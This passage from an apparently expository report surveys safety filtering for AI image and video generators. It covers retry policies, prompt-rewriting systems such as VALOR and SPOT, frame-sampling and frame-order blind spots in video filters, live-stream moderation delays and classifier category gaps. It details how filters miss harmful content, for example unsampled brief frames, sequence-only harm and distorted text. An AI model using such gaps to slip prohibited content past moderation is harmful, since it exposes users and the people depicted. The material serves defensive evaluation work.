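The formula assumes independent draws, with the same p and error rates on every attempt, but real filters make some errors consistently. If a filter reacts to a politician's face, it will block nearly every picture of that politician, and retrying only wastes computing time. If it cannot recognise a militia's flag, its recall for that prompt is close to zero and the first prohibited image will probably pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), on choosing among repeated answers from AI models, includes the correlation between repeated calls to a checker in its model. A service with enough data on its own blocks could add such a correlation to the formula.

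### When to stop or change the prompt

A service rarely knows p for a given prompt, but each block is evidence that p is high. Suppose that 95% of prompts have a p of 0.01 and the other 5% have a p of 0.9. The filter described above blocks about 6% of draws from the safer prompts and 81.5% from the riskier ones. The chance that a prompt is one of the riskier ones is then 42% after one block and 91% after two in a row.

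With numbers like these, one retry with the same prompt is reasonable, because the first block was more likely than not a false alarm or an unlucky seed. After a second block, the service should change the prompt or stop. The right number of retries depends on the mix of prompts and on how harmful a missed output would be. Even one retry is hard to justify for suspected CSAM.

Experiments with computer code point to similarly low limits. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write up to 200 programs for each programming problem and accepted the first that passed some basic tests. An accepted program earned one point if it was correct and lost a fixed number of points if it was faulty. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though the scoring did not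 penalize extra attempts. The models solved the easy problems quickly, so later attempts were mostly on hard problems, where a program that passed was more likely to be faulty.

Those tests never rejected a correct program, and the best limit for images may well differ. But the same selection happens in an image service, because the prompts that still have no picture after several blocks are disproportionately risky.

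Changing the prompt works by lowering p. If a rewrite lowers p from 0.9 to 0.2, the risk from unlimited retries falls from 49% to 2.6% with the same filter. OpenAI's thinking mode, which turns many bad requests into safe pictures, benefits from a similar effect.

### VALOR: rewriting, then adding a suffix

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, describe a system called VALOR that both rewrites prompts and adds instructions. It works in five steps:

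1. VALOR checks the prompt in three ways. It looks for more than 150 blocked words, compares the prompt's embedding with those of known unsafe phrases, and runs a check on cultural values.
2. If any check flags the prompt, VALOR looks for words like "forbidden" attached to an unsafe idea. An image model given "naked running is forbidden" may simply draw a naked runner.
3. A language model rewrites the prompt. Depending on the problem, its instructions are to remove unsafe content, to suggest behaviour or a setting that fits local norms, or to turn a prohibition into a picture of a sign.
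4. The image model generates a picture, and a safety checker examines it.
5. If the picture fails, VALOR adds a suffix such as "in artistic illustration style, with safe and respectful composition" and generates once more.

Only the last step is re-generation in the strict sense, since the rewriting happens before any picture exists. In the published algorithm, VALOR records the checker's result for the new picture but returns the picture either way. A service that adopted the method would need to add a block at that point.

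The check on cultural values uses a list of more than 200 sensitive places and a list of inappropriate acts. It flags only prompts that are similar to an entry on each list, so it should flag pole dancing in a parliament but can pass pole dancing at a party. The lists reflect one group's view of what belongs where. For example, they include a wake as a place and drinking as an act, although drinking at wakes is traditional in Ireland. "Portrait of the leader" and "mocking" are also listed, so political satire could trigger a rewrite.

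This check contributed little in the researchers' own test, which used 412 prompts, about 63% of them violations. Removing it lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 88.8%, a difference of about seven prompts. The other checks may have caught most of the same violations, since words like "nude" and "assault" appear among both the inappropriate acts and the blocked words.

Zhao and colleagues also tested VALOR on 452 prompts with ambiguous intentions, several public sets of risky prompts, and prompts from four kinds of attack. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, VALOR raised the share of safe images from 67.9% to 92.7% on sexual prompts from I2P, a collection of real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. On prompts from the forum 4chan, the share rose from 83.2% to 99.6%.

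These figures come from Stable Diffusion's own filter, which covers only sexual concepts, so they are almost no use for judging violence or bad behaviour at a memorial. That probably explains why Stable Diffusion without VALOR scored 84.9% on the values test, even though most of the prompts were violations. Two other classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, also showed large reductions on the I2P and 4chan prompts, which is better evidence that VALOR removes more than nudity.

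The researchers measured fidelity as CLIP's similarity between picture and prompt, multiplied by 100. On ordinary photo captions, the score was 24.65 with or without VALOR. On the sexual prompts, it rose from 26.70 without VALOR to 27.69 with it, which would be odd if they had compared the cleaned-up pictures with the original requests. If they used the rewritten prompts, the score shows that the image model followed those prompts, but not that users got what they asked for.

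VALOR adds little overhead. The rewriting added between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt, depending on the models, and a picture that fails the check has to be generated once more.

### Iterative prompt refinement: looking at the picture first

A rewriter that works only from text may fail to change a prompt that looks safe but gives a bad picture, or may change a prompt that would have been fine. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid both mistakes by generating a picture first.

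A vision-language model, the refiner, then receives the picture and the original prompt. It outputs either "keep" or a new prompt, from which the image model generates again. The process ends when the refiner outputs "keep" or after a fixed number of rounds. The refiner considers only the latest picture, so it can't use earlier attempts to rule out rewordings that failed.

To train the refiner, the researchers generated pictures from 3,390 risky I2P prompts and had GPT-4.1 choose "keep" or write a safer prompt for each. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the refiner for safe pictures that still matched the original prompt, with a bonus for answering "keep" to discourage unnecessary rewriting.

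The test covered two sizes of refiner, with 50 I2P prompts in each of six categories, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. Without refinement, 49% of the pictures were unsafe. The match score comes from BLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, and a higher score means a closer match.

| Refiner | Rounds allowed | Unsafe pictures | Match with request | Refiner answered "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
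| 3 billion parameters | 1 | 18% | 0.233 | 7.9% |
| 3 billion parameters | 2 | 15% | 0.219 | 12.2% |
| 3 billion parameters | 3 | 13% | 0.212 | 14.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 1 | 19% | 0.245 | 36.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 2 | 17% | 0.240 | 78.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 3 | 16% | 0.239 | 89.0% |

More rounds made the pictures safer but moved them further from the request. The smaller refiner rarely approved a picture, so about 85% of prompts used all three rounds. The algorithm then returns the last picture without showing it to the refiner, so most of the final pictures were never approved. The larger refiner usually stopped before the three-round limit and kept the pictures closer to the request, but slightly more of them were unsafe.

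The results may overstate the method's safety, because one of the two classifiers that graded the pictures, Q16, also supplied the safety reward during training. With Q16 included in the grading, one round left 18% of pictures unsafe, against 24% for POSI, an earlier rewriter that works only from text. When Jeon and colleagues replaced Q16 with a different classifier, the figures were 14% for one round and 13% for POSI. Three rounds brought the rate down to 11%, so checking the pictures repeatedly seems to help somewhat, but checking them once had no clear advantage over rewriting from text alone.

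This method requires more computation than VALOR. Three rounds can require generating four images and running the refiner's check three times, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation as a limitation.

### The two methods on the same prompts

*SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) compares both methods with a new one, also called SPOT. The new method has a language model propose several rewrites of the prompt, picks one that seems safe and stays close to the original, then generates a picture and checks it with a vision-language model. The risky prompts in the table come from a test set on which Stable Diffusion 1.5 without safeguards gave unsafe pictures about half the time. The harmless prompts are 3,000 ordinary photo captions.

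| | VALOR | Iterative refinement | SPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe pictures from risky prompts | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| Harmless prompts left unchanged | 92.4% | 54.9% | 97.7% |

Lee and colleagues had an interest in SPOT doing well, but not in whether VALOR or iterative refinement did better. Iterative refinement let through half as many unsafe pictures as VALOR but changed nearly half of the harmless prompts. It was also the slowest of the three. SPOT was 22.4% faster than VALOR and 61.1% faster than iterative refinement. If those figures mean time saved per picture, iterative refinement took about twice as long as VALOR.

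A service could avoid most needless changes by using the refiner only after its output filter blocks an image or video. Most harmless prompts would then never reach the refiner.

SPOT averaged 1.78 attempts per prompt, and 3.6% of prompts reached its attempt limit without an acceptable picture. In those cases it returned the last picture anyway, as VALOR and iterative refinement do. That is acceptable in an experiment, where researchers want a picture to grade for every prompt, but a real service should send a replacement output or an error.

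### Is it still what the user asked for?

The main objection to rewriting is that the user asked for something else. Lee and colleagues prove that some change is unavoidable. Let u be the chance that the original prompt gives an unsafe picture, and t the highest chance the service will accept. Any method that reaches t must change the distribution of pictures by at least

u − t

when u is the larger of the two. The change here is the "total variation", the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of pictures. If a prompt gives unsafe pictures 60% of the time and the target is 5%, the probability of some set of pictures has to change by at least 55 percentage points. A prompt that already meets the target needs no change, which is a good reason to leave harmless requests alone.

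The bound does not determine what should replace the unsafe pictures, and that matters more to the user. A history teacher might ask for a realistic photograph of a field hospital in 1916, with blood on the stretchers. "Blood" is on VALOR's list of blocked words, so VALOR would rewrite the prompt before generating a picture, and its instructions forbid the rewriter to use the word. The result might be soldiers resting in clean beds. If that picture failed the safety check, the suffix would turn the photograph into an illustration. SPOT's published instructions go further and require a "bright, cheerful, colorful, and relaxed scene" suitable for very young children, which would mislead the class about the war.

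A midwife might ask for a labelled diagram of the milk ducts in the breasts for a leaflet about breastfeeding, and "breasts" is also on VALOR's list. The illustration suffix would do little harm, because the midwife wants a drawing anyway. But the rewriter's instructions recommend "artistic expressions or fantasy metaphors", and a metaphor would be useless in the leaflet. A drawing that looked right but left out some of the anatomy would be worse, because patients might rely on it.

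Sometimes a rewrite reverses the meaning of a prompt. Lee and colleagues took a prompt about xenophobic graffiti in a multicultural neighbourhood and scrambled it with several attack methods. SPOT rewrote one scrambled version as a prompt for a mural celebrating diversity. They present this as a success against attacks, and a racist user would get nothing useful from it. But a charity campaigning against such graffiti would get a picture suggesting that the problem did not exist. The researchers concede that safety and meaning can conflict when the unsafe content is central to the request.

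The usual reply is that a service can tell users about the change or ask for their consent. Telling them is easy, because the service already has both versions of the prompt. VALOR's algorithm saves the original prompt, the rewrite and the final picture together in a report. If the service showed the rewrite beside the picture, the teacher would see at once that the prompt no longer mentioned blood, and why the beds were clean.

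Users are unlikely to notice a safety rewrite unless the system tells them about it, because some image systems also rewrite prompts for ordinary reasons. The rewriter in *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), for example, helps its image model count objects and place text correctly, and it also removes unsafe content before generation. The paper calls this an "interpretable first line of content moderation", but only someone who can read the rewritten prompt can interpret it.

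Disclosure fixes the deception, but the midwife still has no diagram. Asking the user first is better when the change affects the picture's purpose. For example, the service could offer a version without visible injuries and let the user accept, decline or appeal. This adds a step but avoids generating a substitute the user would reject. Editing only the prohibited part of the finished picture, as Singh and colleagues do, would preserve more of the request but still remove the teacher's blood.

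How much a service needs to tell the user depends on the method. Generating again from the same prompt needs no notice, because the picture still matches the original request. If the service adds a style, it should give at least a short notice, since someone who asked for a photograph may not want a watercolour. If it rewrites the prompt, it should show the new wording or ask before generating. A general notice may be enough for the most dangerous categories, but the service should always tell a midwife that it changed a request for an anatomical diagram.

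## Filtering video: frames, sound, order and live streams

A video clip is a series of still pictures, usually with sound, so a service can reuse an image classifier by running it on frames from the clip. This takes few resources and works well for harm that shows in a single picture, such as nudity. It can miss a brief unsafe moment, anything in the soundtrack, and actions that are harmful only because of the order of events.

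### Sampling frames

The filter usually picks a few frames at even intervals, and the classifier scores each one. The service blocks the clip if the highest score exceeds the threshold. The highest score works better than the average because harmless frames can pull the average down even when one frame is explicit. If seven frames score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the average is only 0.2.

*The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that samples 8 frames from clips of 97 frames, or about four seconds. If the samples include the first and last frames, the filter checks frames 1, 15, 28, 42, 56, 70, 83 and 97. A nude figure visible only in frames 43 to 55 would be on screen for about half a second, and the classifier would never receive a frame showing it.

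The table gives the chance of missing an unsafe stretch that begins at a random point in such a clip, assuming 24 frames per second and a classifier that makes no mistakes.

| Length of the unsafe stretch | Time on screen | Chance that no sample falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 frames | 0.13 seconds | 79% |
| 6 frames | 0.25 seconds | 59% |
| 12 frames | 0.5 seconds | 14% |
| 14 frames or more | 0.58 seconds or more | 0% |

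The gaps between samples grow with the length of the clip unless the service takes more samples. Eight samples from a ten-second clip would be about 1.4 seconds apart.

Scoring every frame closes the gaps between sampled frames, but for a four-second clip it means running the classifier on 97 frames instead of 8. It will also block more harmless clips at the same threshold, because the highest of all 97 scores can't be lower than the highest of any 8 of them. A service that starts checking every frame should therefore test its threshold again.

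### Sound and scene descriptions

Frames don't capture what people say. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a video model that also generated synchronised dialogue and sound effects. A clip of a man talking at a desk could pass every frame check even if he were reading out a recruitment speech for a terrorist group.

For Sora 2, OpenAI scanned video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene. It used CSAM classifiers and a multimodal reasoning model it had trained to apply its content policies to decide whether to block a finished video. OpenAI reported recall of 95% to 99.7% for the whole set of safeguards, so these figures don't measure how much the transcripts or descriptions contributed.

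A transcript lets a service check speech with the same tools it uses for text, but it leaves out tone of voice and may leave out screams, gunshots and sexual sounds. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) acknowledges that perfect protections for audio are difficult. It describes scanning transcripts of generated speech and blocking attempts to imitate living musicians or existing works, but mentions no check on other sounds.

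A scene description can include the order of events, which separate frame scores cannot. For example, "A man pours petrol on a car and then lights a match" describes a crime even if no single frame looks like one. But the quality of the description depends on the model that writes it, and OpenAI did not publish how it produced these texts.

Sora no longer runs. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI set 24 September as the end date for developers' access. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that OpenAI dropped both the model and the app but now plans to bring Sora back. A new version could have a different filter.

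### Why the order of frames matters

The order of a clip's frames can change what it shows. In frame A of a three-frame clip, two men stand face to face. In frame B, one man grips the arm of the second, who is leaning far backwards. In frame C, the second man is on the floor and the first is standing over him. The clip shows an assault if the frames run A, B, C, but if they run C, B, A, it shows the first man helping the second to his feet.

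The scores in this table are invented.

| Order | Frame scores | Highest | Average | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | One man throws the other to the floor |
| C, B, A | 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | One man helps the other up |

The two clips have the same highest score, so no threshold blocks the assault and releases the rescue. The filter passes both at a threshold of 0.45 and blocks both at 0.25.

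Cao and colleagues prove this for clips of any length. Shuffling the frames changes the order of the scores but not their values, so the highest score stays the same. The same reasoning applies to a filter that averages the embeddings of the frames. Any classifier applied to that average receives the same input for the original clip and the shuffled one.

The proof matters because some ordinary clips, like the one of the man being helped up, contain much the same frames as harmful ones. Filters don't need to detect shuffled videos themselves, since generators don't normally produce them.

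The proof covers filters that score every frame, but not those that sample frames, because shuffling can move an unsafe frame into or out of a sampled position. It also excludes video models that attach a position to each frame. These models could use the order, but may hardly do so in practice. The researchers tested X-CLIP, which compares videos with text much as CLIP compares pictures with text, on 168 real clips of people in action. Shuffling the frames changed the average similarity from 0.2429 to 0.2430.

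Cao and colleagues call their two proofs elementary, but it is harder to find out whether generators often produce videos that are harmful only when their frames are seen in sequence.

### How often such clips get through

To measure this, Cao and colleagues took prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a public collection for testing video generators. They focused mainly on 52 "sequential action" targets, in which a harmful action breaks down into stages that look harmless. They gave each prompt, unmodified, to the open model LTX-Video and generated four clips with different seeds.

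Q16, the 2022 image classifier that gives one score for inappropriate content, checked eight frames from each clip. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, received the eight frames in order and rated how harmful the clip was as a whole. The researchers counted a clip as a miss if Qwen rated it above 0.5 and Q16 passed all eight frames.

At least one of the four clips was a miss for 17 of the 52 targets (32.7%). Counted by clip, the rate was 26 of 208 (12.5%). The first figure applies to someone willing to try four times, and the second is closer to the rate for a single request. In another category of 71 targets, where the harm depends on linking innocent elements into a story, the unmodified prompts produced no misses.

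The rate is uncertain because the researchers set Q16's threshold using only 30 harmless clips. Different samples of those clips would have put the threshold between 0.28 and 0.88, and the share of targets with a miss between 27% and 62%. Like LTX-Video, four other open generators often produced misses. With one clip per target, they did so on 29% to 46% of the sequential-action targets tested.

Some of these misses were sampling failures, meaning the clip contained an unsafe frame that the filter had not sampled. When the researchers ran Q16 on all 97 frames, it flagged 6 of the 26 clips. The other 20 passed on every frame, so they were order failures by the study's definition. A larger set of 107 misses, which included clips from reworded prompts, had a similar split of 35 sampling failures and 72 order failures. Checking every frame would have reduced the share of sequential-action targets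 with a miss from 32.7% to 25.0%.

"Order failure" here means only that Q16 found nothing wrong with any frame. A better image classifier might have found something. The researchers gave Qwen single frames from 29 of these clips, and it flagged 24% of the clips. But they asked it whether the image showed an unsafe action "that emerges only from the SEQUENCE of frames", which no single image can show. Qwen might have flagged more clips if they had simply asked about violence or injury.

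### What people saw in the clips

The researchers also asked people to rate 61 clips that Qwen had judged harmful but Q16 had passed, along with 64 harmless ones. All 61 came from reworded prompts, so they are not the clips behind the 32.7% figure. The 110 participants were split into five groups of 22, and each group saw the material in only one form. A rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a decision to block.

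| What participants saw | Blocked, clips the filter had passed | Blocked, harmless clips |
|---|---|---|
| The video in its original order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight still frames | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| The video with its frames shuffled | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| The video in reverse | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

Shuffling makes a video jerky and hard to follow, which could lower the ratings whatever the clip shows. Reversed videos still move smoothly, yet people blocked them even less often than shuffled ones, so jerkiness alone probably doesn't explain the lower ratings.

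The participants' question used the same description of the harm as Qwen's, including the phrase about a sequence. That probably lowered the ratings for single frames and scrambled videos. It is less of a problem for the 70.6%, since people who were asked the same question about harmless videos blocked only 5.0% of them.

People mostly agreed with Qwen's ratings of the videos in their original order, confirming 87% of those it rated harmful. If they agreed as often about clips from the unmodified prompts, the 32.7% would fall to 28.5%.

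The eight stills showed most of the harm that people saw in the video, so a service may not need a model that processes full motion. It could give a vision-language model the frames it already samples, together and in order, instead of scoring each one separately.

When this was tried with Qwen, the model's AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.84 for people's ratings. AUC here is the chance that a harmful clip scores higher than a shuffled one. Checking every frame separately gives an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing, because a clip and its shuffled version always get the same score.

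The 0.74 is only a rough guide to how well such a filter would work. The test was partly circular, because Qwen had helped choose the harmful clips it then had to detect. Qwen was also worse than people at using the order. It rated 54% of the shuffled clips as harmful, while a majority of participants rated only 11% that way. Qwen flagged none of the 64 harmless clips, but with so few clips, its false-block rate could still be nearly 5%. A service would need a much larger test that includes harmless videos resembling harmful ones.

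Cao and colleagues built their filter from public components and did not test any live service. Sora 2's reasoning model may have examined frames together, and if so, the proof would not apply to it. The study is good evidence against relying only on separate scores for each frame, but it doesn't show how often any commercial filter fails.

### Videos made from a starting image

Many services can animate a picture that the user uploads, following a text prompt. A harmless picture and a harmless prompt can produce a harmful video. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of two presidential candidates with a request to make "these two people" hug. The picture shows who the people are and the prompt describes the action, so a filter that checks only one of them can't tell what the video will show.

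SafeGen-Bench contains 392 pairs of a starting image and a prompt, in ten categories that include violence, privacy and misinformation. The researchers searched collections of photos and videos for suitable images, had a language model write a prompt for each one, and then checked the pairs by hand. Some categories needed two people in the same picture, so they cut figures out of separate photos and placed them on a shared background.

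Some prompts are harmful by themselves. Given an image of a pair of hands beside a knife, a prompt about chopping vegetables produces a cooking scene. If the prompt instead has the hands stab their owner, the video shows self-harm, but a text filter could recognise that request without the image.

The researchers generated videos with five models. GPT-4o rated frames from each video for harm, and a second model rated the video's quality, including how well it followed the prompt. The table gives average scores.

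| Model | Harm (lower is safer) | Quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gen-3 Turbo | 17.1 | 46.9 |
| Kling 1.0 | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| I2VGen-XL | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| CogVideoX | 44.5 | 66.8 |

The two commercial models, Gen-3 Turbo and Kling, had the lowest harm scores, partly because their services rejected some of the requests. But Gen-3 Turbo also had the lowest quality score, and a model can get a lower harm score just because it fails to animate a punch. All five models are old for late 2026. Newer ones follow instructions better, which could make their videos more harmful unless their safeguards have also improved.

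Ma and colleagues then tested Llama Guard, a text classifier, on the prompts and LlavaGuard on the starting images. They report a failure rate of 80% across seven of the ten categories. Both guards did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the prompt often revealed the harm.

Neither guard checked the finished video, which combines the two inputs. An output filter should have a better chance of catching a fight or an injured animal, because these are visible in the video. It would still struggle with the hugging candidates, because a hug looks harmless and the harm is that it never happened. To block that video, the filter has to recognise the people, and the service needs a rule about showing real people in invented scenes.

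When Sora 2 launched, OpenAI dealt with this problem by restricting uploaded images that showed photorealistic people and not accepting video uploads. By March 2026, it was letting users animate photos of family and friends if they stated that everyone in the picture had consented. It applied stricter rules to these videos, and even stricter ones if anyone looked young. However, users can lie about consent, and no classifier can check it from the photo.

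### Live video

All the checks so far need a finished clip, which a live stream doesn't have. Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026) describes models that generate video frame by frame while the user watches and responds.

In September 2026, McDowell described a system that Runway had designed and tested for the live models it was about to release:

1. The service checks the user's prompt and any uploaded image, faster than it would for an ordinary clip.
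2. As the video plays, the service sends frames to a classifier.
3. If the classifier finds prohibited content, the service halts the stream.
4. Before the user can download or share the video, the service checks it again as a whole.

The classifier is CoPE-B, made by the company Zentropi. The *CoPE-B-A4B-MM* model card covers the version that accepts images and video. This version takes a written policy and the content, and answers with a single digit, 1 if any part of the policy applies and 0 if none does. Like ShieldGemma 2, it saves time by not writing out its reasoning. It also uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each piece of text it processes.

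Its accuracy on video is unknown to outsiders. The scores on the model card are all for text, and Zentropi knows of no standard test for image classifiers that follow a custom policy. The text scores vary a good deal. For violence, precision was 96% but recall was only 56%, which would be worrying in a live filter if it carried over to images. The model also outputs only a single digit, so the service can't see which rule the video broke. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes a newer model that answers many policy questions in one pass.

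### What half a second lets through

According to McDowell, a review takes less than half a second on average. Runway's *Research Papers* page lists live models running at 24 frames per second, so a user could see about 12 prohibited frames before the stream stops. The delay will be longer when a review takes more time than average, and could also be longer if the service doesn't check every frame. If it sent one frame for review every half-second, an unsafe picture that appeared just after a sample could stay up for nearly a second, or 24 frames.

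In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the worst content. Borderline requests sometimes passed it and produced glimpses of prohibited content, such as a woman's nipples, before the stream stopped. That failure seems tolerable for adult nudity, because many users would not mind a brief glimpse and the final check keeps it out of the downloaded file.

The same delay is harder to accept for other content. Half a second is long enough to see a mutilated body or hear a slur. A user filming the screen could also capture 12 frames of a sexual image of a real person, then keep and share them. The final check controls only the service's own copy. For CSAM, no delay is acceptable, so services have to rely mainly on earlier safeguards. Runway compares all uploads with lists of known material and runs a separate classifier to find new material.

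Harm that depends on the order of frames is another problem for this design. McDowell notes that a frame can look fine but be a problem in the context of the full video, which is one reason for the final check. But that check happens after the user who requested the scene has watched it, so it can only stop other people from seeing it. Sending the classifier the last few seconds of frames in order, instead of one frame at a time, might catch some of these scenes while they are still playing, but the review would be slower.

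A service could avoid most glimpses by delaying the video by half a second, much as broadcasters delay live television. The classifier would then usually finish before the frame appeared. The delay would suit someone who is only watching, but it would be much more annoying in a conversation with an animated character or in a generated world that the user steers, because every response would arrive half a second later.

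False blocks are also a bigger problem in a live stream, because each one interrupts the user and a long session includes many checks that could go wrong. At two checks per second, a ten-minute session involves 1,200 checks. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 70% of harmless sessions would be halted. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real errors would cluster and the true figure would be lower. Even so, a threshold that works for single images could be far too strict for a stream. Requiring two flagged frames in a row would prevent many of these halts but leave prohibited content on screen for longer.

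## Harmful images that filters miss

A filter can miss a prohibited image because its developers didn't build it to look for that kind of harm, or because its classifier learned from photographs and the generated image looks too different from them. Other images look harmless, and the harm depends on facts outside the image, such as whether the person shown consented to it. Some users also evade filters, and testers in 2026 still obtained prohibited images from leading services.

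### Categories missing from the filter

The Stable Diffusion filter had no category for violence, and other classifiers have similar gaps. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) checked five conventional classifiers against 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E. Q16 covered the most categories, nine, but not sexual content. NudeNet covered only sexual content, and researchers often run the two together to fill the largest gap. None of the five covered spam.

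*T2I-RiskyPrompt*, the set of risky prompts that Zhang and colleagues used to test filters on Stable Diffusion, adds copyrighted characters and company logos. Qu and colleagues gathered the pictures for UnsafeBench by searching existing collections for unsafe keywords. Zhang and colleagues instead generated pictures from 6,432 prompts, mostly with newer models in mind, and people noted what made each picture risky. These notes help explain why a classifier missed a picture.

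The table shows the share of risky pictures that each classifier flagged. The "NSFW detector" is a classifier for pornography, and Qwen2.5-VL is a small vision-language model.

| Content | NSFW detector | Q16 | Qwen2.5-VL, given category definitions | Qwen2.5-VL, told what to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.8% | 10.5% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| Blood and gore | 2.2% | 88.5% | 91.9% | 91.6% |
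| Illegal trade | 22.7% | 21.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| Company logos | 0.3% | 0.2% | 63.6% | 95.2% |
| Political figures | 0.1% | 32.8% | 96.7% | 96.1% |

The NSFW detector and Q16 have almost opposite strengths, and neither can detect logos. Qwen2.5-VL does much better overall but misses nearly all the pictures of illegal trade when given only a general definition of the category. It found most of them when the researchers gave it the risky elements people had noted for each prompt (last column). Evidently it could recognise the objects but did not connect them with the definition.

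A live filter has no human-written notes on a new picture. A service could still use this result by listing specific objects and situations in its policy. It would need to test the new wording on harmless pictures too, because these figures cover only risky ones.

### Three moderation tools on 1,500 images

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) generated pictures with five open models that developers can use today, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They switched off the built-in filters and used mostly prompts that were deliberately harmful. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 pictures on a scale from "no" harm to "extreme", and each picture received at least four ratings. The researchers counted anything from "mild" upwards as harmful.

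They then ran three tools on the same pictures: Google's ShieldGemma, OpenAI's free moderation model and Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service. Each cell shows recall at a threshold of 0.5, with precision in brackets.

| Category | ShieldGemma | OpenAI | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20.1% (10.0%) | 30.4% (98.2%) | 70.7% (64.7%) |
| Violence and gore | 37.2% (59.3%) | 68.6% (93.4%) | 63.4% (93.7%) |
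| Self-harm | 58.5% (9.4%) | 14.9% (93.3%) | 64.9% (17.5%) |
| Hate | 56.0% (22.4%) | 4.3% (3.5%) | 6.8% (100%) |
| Stereotypes | 31.7% (9.9%) | 8.2% (5.2%) | 0% (0%) |

The researchers summarise these results as high precision but low recall. That is fair for OpenAI's model on sexual content, violence and self-harm, and for Rekognition on violence and hate, but not for ShieldGemma, whose precision was mostly very poor. ShieldGemma did no better than chance at ranking sexual images, which is surprising for a model trained on a policy against them. The researchers' setup may be part of the reason.

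Filters miss some harmful images because the threshold is too high. OpenAI's model caught only about 14 of the 94 self-harm images, even though its ROC-AUC for that category was 0.95, which is close to perfect. Most of the self-harm images scored below the 0.5 threshold. A developer could catch many more by lowering the threshold for that category, but the filter would also block some more harmless images. For hate, the ROC-AUC was 0.49, about the same as guessing, so changing the threshold wouldn't help.

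Borderline images account for some of the other misses. When the researchers counted "mild" images as safe, the OpenAI model's recall rose from 30.4% to 44.4% for sexual content and from 68.6% to 78.3% for violence. Rekognition's recall for sexual content rose to 81.5%, but OpenAI's model still missed more than half of the clearly sexual images.

These results don't measure how often ChatGPT users see such pictures. ChatGPT checks images with a different system from the free moderation model, and OpenAI reports much higher recall for ChatGPT's system in its own tests. The results matter most to small developers who add one of these tools to an open model and assume it covers everything in their policy.

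### Why stereotypes and hate were hardest

The simplest reason filters miss hateful and stereotyped images is that OpenAI's model and ShieldGemma have no image category for either. Giakoumoglou and colleagues therefore counted such an image as caught if the tool flagged it for any reason.

ShieldGemma's 56% for hate looks better than it is. Judging from the published figures, it flagged about 585 of the 1,500 pictures, or 39%, in one category or another. Flagging pictures at random at that rate would have caught about 39% of the hateful pictures and about 39% of the stereotypes, compared with the 32% of stereotypes that ShieldGemma caught.

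Rekognition, by contrast, found about 16 of the 234 hateful pictures and raised no false alarms. It presumably recognises a small number of well-known symbols and little else.

A better list of symbols would still miss some harmful images, because the meaning often depends on how several things in a picture combine. One generated picture showed a rally with British flags, which are not hateful in themselves, and the raters disagreed about whether the rest of the scene suggested hostility towards outsiders. In other pictures, the hateful part was written text. Image models often misspell or distort text, so a tool that looks for exact words may fail to detect a slur with a missing letter, even though a person can still read it.

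The raters also agreed less about these categories. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.85 for sexual content and violence but 0.61 for hate and 0.62 for stereotypes. All eight raters were Greek, and a more varied group might have agreed even less. Another group of raters would therefore have passed some of the pictures counted as misses.

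Disagreement does not explain all of these misses, though. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that all three tools passed pictures with plain references to known hate groups. Qu and colleagues similarly found that two older classifiers, Q16 and GPT-4V (a vision-language model from 2023), missed the same 58 hateful images, some with neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols.

### From photographs to generated pictures

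Many image classifiers are trained on photographs collected from the web. Generated images can differ from those photographs in style, layout and fine detail, which machine-learning researchers call a distribution shift. A classifier that works well on photographs may therefore do worse on generated images.

UnsafeBench was an early attempt to measure the effect. Qu and colleagues took real images from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web pictures, and AI-generated images from Lexica, a gallery of pictures made with models such as Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labelled the images by hand, which left about 10,000 usable ones, 40% of them unsafe.

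They report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1.

| Classifier and category | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter, sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NudeNet, sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded, sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V, sexual | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Q16, hate | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| GPT-4V, hate | 0.556 | 0.254 |

MultiHeaded is the exception. Its developers trained it only on generated pictures, and it did better on those than on real ones, as one would expect if training data caused much of the gap.

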